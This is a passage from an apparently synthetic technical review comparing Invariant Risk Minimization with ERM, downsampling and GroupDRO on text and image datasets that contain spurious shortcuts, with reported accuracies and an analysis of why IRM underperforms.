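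On examples where the hypothesis alone was misleading, IRM scored 65.1 ± 2.3% and ERM 62.6 ± 1.2%. IRM scored 6.0 points lower than ERM where the hypothesis alone pointed to the right answer, and 1.8 points lower where it was uninformative. For word overlap, IRM led by 1.5 points on the misleading examples, using a related accuracy measure, but this was less than the spread between IRM's runs. IRM did no better than ERM on two outside test sets, one designed to expose reliance on word overlap and the other with rewritten premises.

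These natural shortcuts have no oracle, because removing the revealing words would change the sentence. The ceiling is probably well below 90%, since human annotators agreed with each other less often on examples where the hypothesis alone was misleading. Some errors that look like reliance on a shortcut may instead reflect harder examples.

Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data:

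- **Strength**, meaning how often the shortcut is right. As it rose, ERM lost accuracy on misleading examples, while the IRM runs that trained successfully lost less.
- **Prevalence**, meaning the share of examples that contain the shortcut at all. IRM improved as it rose, and with the artificial tokens it beat ERM only at high prevalence.
- **Dataset size.** With small training sets, ERM beat IRM on both natural shortcuts. For word overlap, IRM led only at the largest size tested.

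Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets collapsed to a null predictor. Their training accuracy was also close to chance, so these failures were visible without test data.

The squared-loss calculation for Colored MNIST suggests that a rare shortcut is harder for IRMv1 to remove than a common one, even if it is just as misleading when it appears. Suppose only a fraction π of the images had a colour, and a model used colour for those images and the digit for the rest. The benefit of using colour would shrink in proportion to π, but the penalty would shrink in proportion to π². The λ needed for the digit predictor to have the lower IRMv1 objective would therefore rise from about 25 to about 25/π, which is 500 if one image in twenty has a colour.

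### Shortcuts with different causes

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, reported much larger gains on text. They trained only a linear classifier on features from a small, frozen pretrained language model. They chose λ = 100 based on accuracy on test data with the shortcut reversed, so their scores show what IRM can do with favourable tuning.

They created shortcuts in three ways. In one, the label determined which word they inserted throughout the text, much as the label determines colour in Colored MNIST. In another, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the last, they left the text unchanged and kept mainly examples in which an existing feature, such as the length of a film description, matched the label. They applied each method to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions.

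When the shortcut reversed, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 points, but it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data that resembled the training set. The results for the hidden factor are less reliable than the others. In the paper's search over λ, ERM scored higher than IRM at all four values, on every task and at every level of label noise, which conflicts with the main results.

On the news articles, IRM beat ERM with label noise but not without it. With 25% noise and a shortcut that depended on the label, IRM scored 80.5% and ERM 30.9%. Without noise, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3%. The topic of an article is easy to recognise, so ERM did well until the experimenters corrupted the labels. On the other two tasks, IRM stayed ahead without added noise, by 26 points for book reviews and 17 for film descriptions.

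Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link at test time. They also mislabelled a quarter of the training examples. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM's gain was 44 points for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, and 27 for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. As with the news articles, IRM helped less where the text made the right answer easier to recognise.

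Their last dataset was film reviews, with an actor's name inserted into 5% of them as a sign of positive or negative sentiment. At λ = 100, IRM reduced the accuracy gap between reviews with a matching name and reviews with a misleading one from 29.6 points to 5.5, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. As on coloured digits, IRM used the shortcut less but also made worse use of the rest of the input. The features were fixed, so the drop in accuracy must come from how the classifier weighted them.

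### When the data source predicts the label

Combining text from several hospitals or websites can accidentally create a shortcut. If one hospital's notes mention drug abuse more often, a model can learn that hospital's abbreviations as a sign of drug abuse. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical notes and online posts in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this.

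They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data, averaged over five runs. Downsampling discards training examples until the label is equally common in both sources, then trains by ERM.

| Task | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 85% | 87% |
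| Death of a hospital patient | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| Hate speech in online posts | 51% | 51% | 61% |

IRM's leads over ERM are no larger than the variation between runs. Downsampling did better on all three tasks using the same information as IRM, namely which source each text came from.

IRM's own condition may be part of the problem. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in positive documents as in negative ones, in both sources. If 20% of documents are positive in one source and 80% in the other, a document with the phrase has a 50% chance of being positive in the first and a 94% chance in the second. The phrase is equally informative in both, but IRM would treat it as spurious because its average label differs. Downsampling both sources to the same proportion of positive documents removes the difference. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the proportions of the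 labels fixed, and warn that their results may not hold otherwise.

### Violated assumptions or adequate features

IRM may perform poorly on natural data because the data violate its assumptions. This fits the hospital notes, where useful phrases violate the invariance condition, and Medina and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, where the shortcut satisfies it. It may also apply to WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts on which Grunenwald and colleagues report no consistent advantage for IRM.

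Zhou and colleagues propose measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. This simple check can reveal some of these problems before training, and they recommend doing it before blaming the algorithm. On Colored MNIST, colour's correlation with the label is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. In Medina and colleagues' Waterbirds environments, the correlation between background and label is 0.31 in both. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a large difference in one feature's correlation does not guarantee that the others vary enough.

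Another explanation is that ERM already learns good enough features, so there is little for IRM to improve. That is plausible for smiling faces and for news articles with clean labels. On Waterbirds, the features were good enough, but ERM weighted them poorly. Its worst-group accuracy on CLIP features was only 52.7%, while GroupDRO reached 79.8% with the same features. Training with group labels improved the weighting more than IRM's penalty did.

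Neither explanation accounts for the experiment with artificial tokens in SNLI. The token's reliability differed between the environments while the relation between the sentences and the label stayed the same, so IRM's main assumption held by design. ERM also left room for improvement, scoring almost ten points below the oracle when the token was always wrong, but IRM recovered less than half of that gap. The most likely causes of this shortfall are the weaker IRMv1 penalty and the difficulty of training a large network with it.
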